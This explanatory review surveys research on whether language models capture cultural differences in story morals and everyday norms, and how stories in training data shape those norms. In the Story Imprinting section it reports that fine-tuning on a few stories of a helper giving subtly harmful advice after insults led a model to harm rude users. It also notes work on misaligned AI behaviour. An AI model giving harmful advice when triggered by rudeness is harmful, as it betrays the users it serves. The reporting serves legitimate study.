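Wu and Piper compared the lessons that people and models draw from stories. They used Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, including *The Woman in the Dunes* from Japan and *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* from Korea. They used translation software to put every summary into all 14 languages, which made 196 passages. Three people who were fluent in the passage's language and lived in a matching region read each passage and wrote its moral in one sentence, giving 588 human morals.

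GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models did the same task. They were prompted to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned. All seven are well behind the best models of late 2026.

To compare morals, Wu and Piper turned each sentence into a vector and calculated the cosine between pairs, much as Quixote did when it matched story events to actions. Two people who read the same story in different languages wrote morals with an average similarity of 0.42. For two people who read it in the same language, the similarity was only 0.011 higher. The p-value was 0.054, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up about 5 percent of the time if language made no difference. (The paper's appendix reports a gap of 0.010 with a p-value of 0.005, so the evidence for a difference may be stronger, but the difference is equally small.)

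Scores for pairs of morals from the same language typically varied by about 0.15 around their average, so a gap of 0.01 is tiny. On this measure, two readers in Warsaw disagree about a story's lesson almost as much as a reader in Warsaw and one in Cairo. Readings of particular stories could still differ more across cultures, but with one novel per country and three readers per passage, the study had little power to detect this. Wu and Piper warn against drawing general conclusions about cultures from their data.

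The morals GPT-4o and Gemini drew from the stories had an average similarity of 0.47 to those drawn by people reading in the same language, higher than the 0.43 between two people. The smaller models scored between 0.34 and 0.40.

Across languages, though, the models drew more similar morals from a story than people did. GPT-4o's morals for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.68, and Gemini's had 0.57, compared with 0.42 for people. The paper's main text lists two of the smaller models as exceptions, but its detailed results show all seven varying less than people did.

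For example, nearly all of the 14 morals GPT-4o gave for a Dutch detective novel mention justice, as do half of Gemini's. Only one of the 14 human morals that Wu and Piper print beside them does. A Czech reader wrote "Even an old hand can make a mistake", an American advised trusting your gut, and a French reader concluded that some truths are better left unrevealed.

### Why a model can be close to readers and still miss their differences

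A simplified example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the lessons readers draw from "The Ant and the Grasshopper" are scored from 0 ("work hard") to 10 ("share what you have"). Three readers in one country answer 2, 4 and 6, and three in another answer 4, 6 and 8. A model's answer is 5 in both countries.

The readers' average answers are 4 in one country and 6 in the other, and the model's answers do not reflect that difference. Measured by average distance, the model still matches the readers in each country better than they match one another. Its answers are on average 1.7 points from a reader's, while the readers' answers are on average 2.7 points apart.

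Asking readers which answer they prefer would not reveal the problem. If every reader chose between the model's answer and each compatriot's, and always took the one closer to their own, the model would win five of the six comparisons in each country. It would win because its answer is in the middle, which is also why it erases the difference between countries.

Wu and Piper's preference survey had a similar outcome. Readers in all 14 languages saw pairs of morals for five of the stories and picked the better one, making more than 2,100 choices. They strongly favoured morals written for the story they were judging over morals written for another story. When people had written both morals, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. But they preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral, including those written for the same story by people from their own language and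 region.

Readers may simply have liked the model's fluent phrasing, which is hard to separate from the lesson itself. One human-written moral for the detective novel was "Selflessness means a lot", which few people would choose over a polished sentence about justice and courage. The survey also couldn't show whether the model gave similar morals across countries, because no reader saw the ones it gave to readers elsewhere.

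This matters beyond story morals because developers often train models on people's choices between answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the responses to express different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers fitted only 41 percent of people's preferences. The models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression and away from tradition and security.

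In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a religious person can only choose the least bad of them, and training on that choice will not teach the model to offer anything else. When models produced sets of four responses in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained a response expressing traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60 percent, so the models could evidently express traditional values when asked for a range.

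The models' morals in Wu and Piper's study also expressed a narrow range of values. GPT-4o and Gemini labelled each moral with any of the ten values in Schwartz's theory that it expressed. By GPT-4o's labels, 36 percent of the human morals expressed none of the ten, compared with under 3 percent of the models' morals. The models favoured values that were already common among the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and neglected rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. According to research that Wu and Piper cite, societies broadly agree on which values matter most and differ more in how much they endorse the unpopular ones. If so, the models neglected the values that best distinguish one society from another. The labels are rough, however, since by Gemini's labels only 5 percent of the human morals expressed none of the values.

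### What could have exaggerated the flattening?

Much of the variety that the models lacked may be individual rather than cultural. Each pair of human morals came from two different people, while each pair of model morals came from a single model. One person who wrote 14 morals for the same story, each time posing as a different nationality, would probably repeat themselves too. People who shared a language agreed hardly more than people who didn't, so almost all the human variety in this study was between individuals. Wu and Piper collected only one moral per language from each model for each passage. A better test would collect several, to see whether a model's morals differ more between languages than within one.

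Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. The models were told that the moral should "reflect values that are important and widely accepted in your culture", while human readers were asked to write the story's central lesson. A model that followed its instructions would avoid unusual readings, even if it could produce them.

Wu and Piper also discarded about 12 percent of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's output, and collected replacements. This was reasonable because people who do paid tasks online sometimes use AI. But some of the discarded morals may have been genuine, such as "Letting go of the one you love can be the greatest act of love", which plenty of people could have written unaided. Discarding conventional answers makes the remaining human ones look more varied and less like the models' answers. This biases the comparison towards the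 finding that models vary less than people, and against the finding that GPT-4o and Gemini are close to human readers. Both findings held when Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back.

Machine translation could have hidden cultural differences by turning a loaded local term into a neutral one, or created false differences through errors. Readers of translated summaries agreed with each other about as much as readers of originals, which suggests that translation did not have a large effect overall. The use of summaries may matter more, because a few hundred words of plot leave out most of what a novel shows about manners, such as how a guest enters a house or who speaks first at the table. Readers might disagree more about the lesson if they saw those details.

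### When a model retells the lesson

Models also write stories, and their version of a lesson may differ from what its original tellers meant. Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Same Lesson, Different Story* using proverbs, which fix the lesson in advance. They collected 414 proverbs across 15 languages. Four open models, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3, wrote a short story from each English or Arabic proverb and another from its counterpart in a different language, producing about 13,000 stories in total.

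Some proverbs and their counterparts in other languages use very different imagery. An Arabic proverb warns that someone who doesn't know what a falcon is will roast it. The English equivalent is "You never miss the water till the well runs dry." Both are about failing to value something, but a falcon, unlike water, also suggests prestige in Arab cultures.

The main result was that the lesson mostly stayed the same across languages, while the story around it changed. Given the Arabic proverb about dogs that bark while the caravan moves on, a model wrote about a man named Ahmed and his caravan on a hard desert journey. Given the German version, it wrote about a romance writer who keeps working despite distractions. "More haste, less speed" led to a story about someone who rushes to a job interview and fails, while its translated counterpart led to one about a café worker who stays calm and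 succeeds.

Alshaalan and colleagues also measured how closely each character was associated with words for power, such as "leader", or for weakness, such as "victim". When the model worked from a translated proverb, characters who were acted upon scored lower on power, while characters who acted scored about the same. Among 500 closely matched pairs of stories, 96 percent differed in who did the acting. But the researchers had selected these pairs partly because their characters' roles had changed, so the figure can't be taken as typical of the whole collection.

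The different models' stories were very similar to one another, with scores between 0.78 and 0.88. This fits Wu and Piper's finding that models vary little, which has a parallel in how models estimate survey answers from different societies. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated short stories would score. It is also unclear how many of the changes were due to language, because even two stories that a model writes from the same English proverb will usually have different characters and settings. No readers from the cultures concerned judged whether the stories seemed authentic.

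Still, the examples show how a model could keep a story's lesson but lose a norm. Given an Arabic proverb about finding good in misfortune, one model wrote about a granddaughter and her grandparents coping with illness in the family. Given the translated counterpart, it wrote about a girl and a local football team whose match is disrupted. Both stories teach that bad events can bring unexpected opportunities, but only the first could also show a reader what a granddaughter owes her grandparents when one of them is ill.

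## Whose stories are models trained on, and do they shape the models' norms?

When a model turns a proverb into a story about a job interview, the setting probably comes from its training text. Commercial developers disclose little about that text, so researchers rely on open corpora, older disclosures and inferences from models' output.

A few facts about the books used in training are public. BERT, which later learned to tell Goofus from Gallant, first learned English from Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) describes the novels as typical commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including much romance and fantasy. It also cites the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. But most training text comes from web pages, where stories are harder to find and count.

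### Where the stories are

Johnson and colleagues searched for stories in Dolma by scoring short passages on 12 features. Five concern the people in a passage: how far it follows one person's point of view, how central their emotions and their thoughts are, whether their condition changes, and whether there is conflict. Four concern the setting: how concrete the language is, how clearly the passage establishes a time and a place, and how much it appeals to the senses. The last three measure how densely events occur, how often one clearly follows another in time, and how often one causes or enables the next.

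Human annotators labelled 400 passages. A language model labelled tens of thousands more, and the researchers used its labels to train two classifiers small enough to run on 13.3 million three-sentence passages. On the features for people and setting, the classifiers' average agreement with human labels was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Two humans agreed about as well, at 0.69 to 0.75.

Most documents scored near the minimum on all five features concerning people, even though three-quarters of the passages had already passed a filter for probable narrative. Because this filter skewed the sample towards stories, the study can't show what share of Dolma consists of stories.

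Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, both scored high on point of view and conflict. Wikipedia scored low on both. Among topics, literature and social life scored high on point of view, while crime and law scored high on conflict but low on point of view. Personal blogs, user reviews, comment sections and creative writing also scored high on point of view.

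About two-thirds of the passages came from general web pages and a fifth from news, while Reddit supplied only about 4 percent and Gutenberg 2 percent. A document's source is also a poor predictor of how story-like it is, since this varied within a single source, on average, 96 percent as much as it did across the whole sample. A developer could not add more stories to a corpus just by adding more of one source.

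These differences could matter if stories teach norms. Someone who complains on a forum about a guest who came empty-handed may state the rule, describe the breach and express anger at it in three sentences. A crime report may describe a theft without including anyone's opinion of it. A Victorian novel may teach the manners of its period.

None of the 12 features records which society a story comes from or which norms it contains, so a complaint about a queue-jumper would score much the same whether it was set in Leeds or Lagos. Johnson and colleagues compared English web pages with pages translated from Arabic, German and French. The Arabic pages were more firmly tied to places, but the profiles were broadly similar, which does not imply that the pages contain similar norms.

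A story's setting also doesn't reveal who wrote it. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, point out that English text about another country's norms may come from people who live there or from outsiders. They found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West considered political violence and wife-beating. They suggest that English text about these countries often mentions such violence. Foreign news mostly reports what went wrong, and a model could mistake what writers often mention for what local people accept.

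### What a model writes when asked for another country's stories

Another way to study the question is to examine the stories a model produces. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o-mini, 50 for each of 236 countries, by asking for a "potential" Norwegian story, a "potential" Angolan story and so on.

In the typical American story, a woman returns to her small hometown after stressful years in the city. She learns that the town is losing its traditions or that a developer threatens it, then organises a community event and decides to stay. Of the 50 American titles, 23 begin with "The Last Train". In the typical Norwegian story, a village girl meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she often rallies the village in response. In one Ghanaian story, young people are absorbed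 in their smartphones until the heroine organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances.

Rettberg and Wigers contrast the generated Norwegian stories with Norway's best-known folktales. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, defeats his opponents by cunning, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never considers going back. A reader could learn from Askeladden that leaving home is fine and that trickery can deserve a reward, while the generated stories teach loyalty to the village.

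Rettberg and Wigers note that the American version closely resembles Hallmark films, a series of formulaic American television films, and self-published romance novels. Yet romance is almost absent from the generated stories. If they simply mirrored the training text, they should contain many more love affairs, so the model must have done more than learn an American plot and add Norwegian scenery. The removal of sexual and violent material from the training text, or later training to avoid such subjects, may also have shaped the stories.

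The prompt may also have contributed. When Rettberg and Wigers left out the word "potential", the model usually wrote in the country's own language. Asking for "a Norwegian story" may also invite a display of heritage that a Norwegian writer would see no need for. The researchers closely read the stories from only four countries, sampled many others, and did not count how many of the 11,800 follow the shared plot. A model that can't write a convincing Norwegian story might still give good advice to a guest in Oslo. The stories are therefore only indirect evidence about the training text, and weaker evidence about norms.

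### Four explanations for one default

Suppose a model that knows nothing about its user advises a host to unwrap a present at once. This advice is good in some countries but bad in Indonesia. Models' default advice fits English-speaking countries best, and their default norms resemble the norms they describe for the United States. At least four things could explain this.

- **The mix of languages.** Most of the training text is in English, so English speakers' customs outweigh the rest.
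- **Stories or commentary.** The model may have read many scenes in which people tear off the wrapping paper. It may instead have read etiquette columns that tell hosts to do so.
- **Later training.** The people who rated the model's answers, or the developer's written rules, may have favoured this advice.
- **The wording of the test.** The same model might answer differently in Indonesian, or if the question called the present an offering.

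These explanations are compatible, so they are hard to separate. Training a model on more Indonesian text would also expose it to more Indonesian stories and etiquette advice.

### More of another language

AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared models trained on different mixes of languages. They selected 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans with matching age, sex, education, class and marital status from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They then asked each model to answer 30 of the survey's questions as each of these people. For questions with ordered options, the model's score was

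score = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (number of options − 1)

On a question with four options, a model that was one step off would score 0.67.

The most informative comparison is between LLaMA-2-Chat, trained mainly on English, and AceGPT-Chat, which other developers made by training LLaMA-2-Chat further on Arabic and English text. The table gives their average scores as percentages.

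| Survey answers | Language of the questions | LLaMA-2-Chat | AceGPT-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | Arabic | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Egyptian | English | 48.0 | 46.2 |
| American | Arabic | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| American | English | 63.9 | 54.6 |

The extra training brought the model closer to Egyptians only when the questions were in Arabic, and that gain was about half as large as the losses in agreement with Americans. Part of this trade-off comes from the scoring, because AlKhamissi and colleagues excluded cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, so no reply could fully match both. But when the questions were in English, the model moved away from both groups, which suggests that the training also did some general damage.

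This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on more Arabic text, because AceGPT's developers had also adapted it to Arabic users. mT0-XXL, a model with a more balanced mix of many languages, matched the Egyptians slightly worse on average than any of the others. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) likewise found no convincing evidence that multilingual models capture moral differences between countries better than models trained on one language.

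Researchers can also trace a model's output back to its training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) did this for the food and clothing that OLMo-7B, an open model, associated with 110 cultures. For cultures that appeared often in the training text, the model produced more items it had memorised in connection with that culture. For some rare cultures it produced no such items, and it tended to fall back on items common in the corpus overall.

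Moral judgments are harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked for overlaps between a newer OLMo model's moral reasoning and its training text, and found that answers in different languages matched different parts of the corpus. But the matches were sparse and appeared mostly in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions, so they don't show where those decisions came from.

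### Raters and wording

Later training can change how well a model handles a culture, but the result depends on what the model learned before. *CARE* (2025) trained models on the preferences of native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. A fairly small set of these preferences improved cultural awareness more than generic preference sets 3 to 17 times its size did. But models that started with little cultural awareness hardly improved. Raters' preferences may help a model use what it learned about a culture in pretraining, but may not make up for what pretraining left out.

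The language of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model's answer suits a culture. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) put 1,623 prompts to several models and scored how well each answer suited Arabic culture, from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 when the prompts were in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. The same model produced all three scores, so its training alone can't explain the difference. Translation may have exaggerated the difference, since software translated the prompts into English and Chinese and the answers back into Arabic for scoring. One model, Qwen3-30B, scored higher in English than in Arabic.

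Small changes in wording within one language also affect the results. Ramezani and Xu had older GPT models complete sentences such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable". When they began the sentence with "People in [country] believe" instead, the answers fitted the survey data substantially worse. A researcher who used only the second wording would have concluded that the models captured the surveyed norms much less accurately.

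### Teaching a model the survey answers

Ramezani and Xu also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on explicit statements of what people in many countries think. The statements took the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [moral rating]", with ratings from the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey. In one version of the experiment, they left a fifth of the countries out of training and tested the model on those.

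The table shows how the model's judgments correlate with people's ratings in the unseen countries, and with English speakers' ratings of statements that are less controversial around the world, such as that one should not kill people.

| Survey used for training | Unseen countries, before | Unseen countries, after | Widely shared norms, before | Widely shared norms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 0.225 | 0.759 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
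| Pew | 0.055 | 0.764 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The gains may come from learning the average rating of each topic rather than from successful transfer to new countries. Each correlation covers every combination of topic and country, and only the countries were new. Most societies condemn violence against other people more than divorce, so a model that gave every unseen country the average rating for each topic would score well without any information about how those countries differ. When Ramezani and Xu left out topics instead of countries, the World Values Survey correlation rose only from 0.286 to 0.508.

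The model's worse performance on widely shared norms is a drawback, and its cause is unclear. Learning local differences may have weakened what the model had learned about shared norms, or training on thousands of nearly identical sentences may have degraded the small model overall. The sentences were explicit commentary, so the experiment can't show how training on stories would affect the model.

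### Can stories alone change a model?

In a cleaner comparison, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. The version trained partly on novels was better at predicting words such as "you", "she", "want" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. When the researchers had it generate 50 sentences, about half included dialogue. The passages it had learned most about from fiction all showed several characters talking, thinking about or touching one another, often at a turning point in the plot. The model evidently learned about social interaction, which is where norms apply, from novels, but Roland and So did not test its norms.

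The closest evidence on norms comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned current chat models on thousands of short synthetic stories about people. In one set of stories, a helper's body language suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, although they never said so and always gave good advice. The researchers then asked the model to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, 16 percent after stories about helpers who disliked them, and 43 percent after neutral stories.

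Stories rarely state everyday norms, but models might still learn them from characters' reactions. If a model can pick up a dislike of spreadsheets from a description of fingers pausing over a keyboard, it could plausibly pick up a dislike of queue-jumping from a description of a cashier raising an eyebrow.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A custom that appears in a small share of a model's training stories could therefore influence the model, although the same share would probably have a weaker effect in a huge pretraining corpus than in a small fine-tuning set.

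*Story Imprinting* also found that models learn more from characters who resemble the helpful assistant they play. In one test, some characters argued for putting future generations first, and others for putting people alive today first. The two groups differed only in their position and in objects such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup. The model's answers to open questions favoured future generations 55 percent of the time when the characters from elite universities did, and 21 percent of the time when those characters favoured people alive today.

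If nationality works like a university sweatshirt, simply adding stories from a neglected society might do little to change a model's norms. The model could learn how Indonesian characters receive presents and still not adopt their conduct, because the assistant it plays resembles other characters instead. This is speculation, since *Story Imprinting* did not vary the characters' culture, but it is testable.

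In other work from 2026, the effects of stories and commentary are harder to separate. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misconduct in Claude models partly with stories about well-behaved AIs, but are unsure which feature of the stories helped. They had emphasised psychologically healthy characters, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written account of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values depending on which account the documents discussed. Explicit commentary can therefore also shape a model, partly by changing what it learns from later training.

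None of this work trained models on the stories of different societies and then measured the models' everyday norms. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey by Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), lists the effect of narratives in pretraining among the open questions. It is unknown whether stories in particular give models their default norms.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

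Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Pretraining* that such an experiment is feasible. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. Adding documents about good behaviour cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened the effects but did not remove them.

A version for everyday norms could compare two societies, A and B, that disagree about whether to open presents immediately. Researchers would train four models on the same shared corpus, then add a different combination to each: stories from A or B, and commentary from A or B, such as etiquette guides and advice columns. The amount of each kind of text would be the same for every model, and all the added text would be in English, so language could not explain any difference. The researchers would then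 ask each model for advice without naming a country. The invented figures below show how often each model recommends opening the present at once, as people in A do.

| | Commentary from A | Commentary from B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from A | 80% | 70% |
| Stories from B | 45% | 35% |

If changing the stories moved the advice by 35 points whichever commentary the model read, and changing the commentary moved it by 10, the stories would be the main cause. If the advice changed only when both came from the same society, the effect would depend on the combination of stories and commentary.

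Testing the other explanations would require further comparisons. Repeating the experiment with text in the original languages would show what language adds. Testing the models before and after identical later training would show whether that training preserves the difference, and varying the raters would show how much the raters contribute. Asking each question in several ways would show which differences depend on the wording. People in A and B would also have to judge the same situations.

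A control model trained on neutral stories is also necessary. In *Story Imprinting*, GPT-4.1 chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16 percent of the time. After training on stories in which both sides had equally prestigious advocates, that rose to 69 percent. Without this control, the researchers could have attributed a shift to the elite characters when almost any of the stories would have caused it.

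One model family would not be enough either. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that selecting fine-tuning data by a method that helped one family could harm another.

Finding suitable stories may be the hardest part of the experiment. The two sets should come from the same period and be about equally story-like, which Johnson and colleagues' classifiers could check. Narrators often comment on their characters' conduct, so separating stories from commentary would take some editing. The experiment would also need stories that people in each society wrote for one another. Synthetic stories would be easier to control, and *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) already offers three million model-written fables, partly for studying how models learn moral concepts, but a model asked for Norwegian stories might well reuse a stock plot, such as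 a girl going into the forest to save her village.

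## How accurately do models know how everyday norms differ between societies?

Nobody has yet isolated what stories contribute to a model's norms, but researchers can measure what a model has learned from all its training about norms in different societies. To do this, they need ratings of the same behavior from people in many places.

### Ratings from 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024 (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*). Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of 10 situations, for a total of 150 scenarios. The behaviours include talking, eating, crying, flirting, bargaining and shouting in anger, but not queueing or gift-giving. The situations include a funeral, a library, a bus, a job interview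 and a party.

Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). To avoid tiring participants, the researchers gave each one a random selection of scenarios, so about 54 people on average rated each scenario in each society. Some participants also said what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would see as its main problem, for instance that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or not sensible.

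The participants were not a representative sample of their societies. The researchers recruited them through email, social media and survey companies. Their average age was 27, and about 70 percent of those whose status was known were students. Their values still resembled those of the wider population. Across 61 societies, the strength of religious belief in this sample correlated at 0.81 with results from representative surveys. This supports the norm ratings only indirectly, because the representative surveys did not ask about behaviors such as crying on a bus.

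The study found that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. People nearly everywhere find it more appropriate to talk at a party than to shout at a funeral. To adapt to different societies, a model has to capture the smaller differences between them.

### Wrong in size or wrong in order

Suppose people in three societies rate eating on a bus at −1, 0 and 1 on average. The table shows these invented ratings and the estimates of three hypothetical models.

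| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average rating | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Compression compares the size of the differences:

compression = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of people's average ratings across societies

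The standard deviation (SD) measures how far numbers typically lie from their average. A value below 1 means the model understates the differences between societies. Cross-cultural accuracy is the correlation, across societies, between the model's estimates for one scenario and people's ratings. It is 1 when the estimates rise and fall in step with the ratings, and −1 when they move in opposite directions.

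Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but places them too close together. If it always shrinks differences to 0.4 of their real size, someone who knew this could multiply them by 2.5 to recover the ratings. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but rates the strictest society as the most relaxed, which rescaling would not correct. Model 3 makes both mistakes, and its two scores are close to those of real models.

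A model could also rate eating on a bus one point too low in all three societies without changing either score, so researchers also measure the average error within each society.

### What four models estimated

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, compares the survey with four models' estimates. The researchers asked each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate their average rating. They asked five times for each combination of society and scenario and averaged the answers.

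The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which understated the differences between societies and did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. Before testing GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they registered predictions that these models would show the same two patterns. Both predictions held for all three.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Cross-cultural accuracy, corrected for noise | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
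|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

On average, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half the size the survey measured. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Depending on the model, cross-cultural accuracy was below 0.3 for 49 to 66 percent of the scenarios.

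Chance error in the survey explains only a little of this. Averages of about 54 ratings are inexact, which makes societies look more different than they are and lowers any correlation with the ratings. Correcting for this error raises compression to between 0.47 and 0.54. The corrected accuracy figures in the table also account for variation in a model's answers to the same question.

The large number of students in the survey does not explain the result either. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate university students' ratings, its answers changed, but their correlation with the students' ratings was only slightly higher than that of its ordinary estimates (0.30 compared with 0.28).

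The table does not rank the models fairly, because GPT-5 and Gemini generated intermediate reasoning before answering and GPT-5.4 did not. The best models of late 2026 are newer than all four in the table and may be more accurate.

### Better on kissing than on newspapers

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average cross-cultural accuracy was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The four models largely had difficulty with the same behaviours.

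Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that models were more accurate on scenarios where vulgarity made up a larger share of the problems participants named. This held even after controlling for how much societies differed about each scenario, since larger differences give a model more variation to predict (partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54). The same was not true of complaints that a behaviour was inconsiderate or lacked sense.

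The researchers suggest that writers may discuss differences between societies over vulgar behaviour more explicitly than other differences. A travel guide may well warn couples about kissing in public, but it is unlikely to cover reading a newspaper on a bus.

Models could also be relying on a general impression of how liberal a society is. In the Global Study, societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially towards vulgar behaviour. Whether people called something vulgar also depended mostly on the behaviour and very little on the situation. Knowing how liberal a society is would therefore help a model estimate how people there judge kissing in all ten situations. Estimating how they judge reading a newspaper at a job interview would require more specific knowledge.

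Both explanations are tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. Standing in the wrong place in a pharmacy and unwrapping a present too early are not vulgar, so models may do no better on them than on newspapers, but the survey cannot confirm this.

### Are richer societies better represented?

The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. For each society, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling averaged the size of each model's errors over the 150 scenarios, after removing any general tendency to rate that society too high or too low. Across 85 societies, these averages correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

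This pattern could arise even if models knew no more about rich societies than about poor ones. Norms in more developed societies tend to lie closer to the average of all societies, so a model that gave the worldwide average for every society would do well there. Average ratings in these societies also vary more from one scenario to the next. The models exaggerate this variation everywhere. Their estimates for a single society spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's ratings did, so they would come closer to the ratings in societies where the variation is large.

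Controlling for both features removed most of the link with development, and all of it in some models. The researchers could not cleanly separate the causes because development and widely spread ratings are closely correlated.

The researchers also measured how much of each society's difference from the average of all societies the models reproduced, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The models averaged 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. So although the models made smaller errors for Western societies, they captured no more of what sets those societies apart, and possibly less, though the margins of uncertainty overlap.

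### Asking in the local language

These tests used English prompts, but most survey participants had answered in other languages. The researchers repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the language of the local questionnaire. Cross-cultural accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression rose from 0.41–0.47 to 0.58–0.82, meaning that the societies differed more from one another than they had with English prompts, though still less than in the survey.

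Larger estimated differences between societies are not necessarily more accurate. If a model gave higher numbers in German than in Turkish, whatever the society, asking about each country in its own language would produce a difference between Germany and Turkey even if the model had no information about either. The researchers checked for such effects by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Asking in each society's own language instead of English brought the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones in two of the four models. Neither improvement was larger than its standard error, so both could easily be due to chance.

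Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both societies answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain why their ratings differ. For scenarios rated in both societies, the researchers compared the difference a model estimated with the difference in people's ratings. A slope of 1 would mean that the model reproduced these differences in full, and a slope of 0 that it captured none of them. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic.

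Although the prompts named the society in question, the models' answers did not reflect how the two societies differ, and asking in Arabic did not help. A company offering the same assistant in both countries could not rely on the language of the conversation to make its answers fit local norms.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) offers a reason why using the local language helps less than one might expect. It compares about 80 models in 13 locales on questions about local culture and on culturally neutral questions, in English and in the local language. Suppose a model's score on neutral questions falls from 90 to 70 percent when the language changes from English to Thai, while its score on questions about Thailand falls only from 60 to 55. Its weaker Thai lowers its scores by about 20 points in general, so using Thai must have offset about 15 points of that loss on the questions about Thailand.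 Such an advantage appeared in nearly all settings, though weak command of the language often hid it. The questions tested local knowledge, not judgments of conduct, but a similar trade-off could affect how well models know norms.

### The default is a model's idea of America

Users do not always mention where they live, so a model's default norms matter too. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling had the four models rate all 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared these ratings with each model's own estimates for the 90 named societies. Three models' ratings were closest to their estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States a close second.

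A model's default ratings are closer to the ratings it attributes to Americans than to Americans' own answers. When the researchers compared the defaults with what people had reported in the survey, the United States was only the 4th to 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model. The defaults can therefore differ from an American user's norms too.

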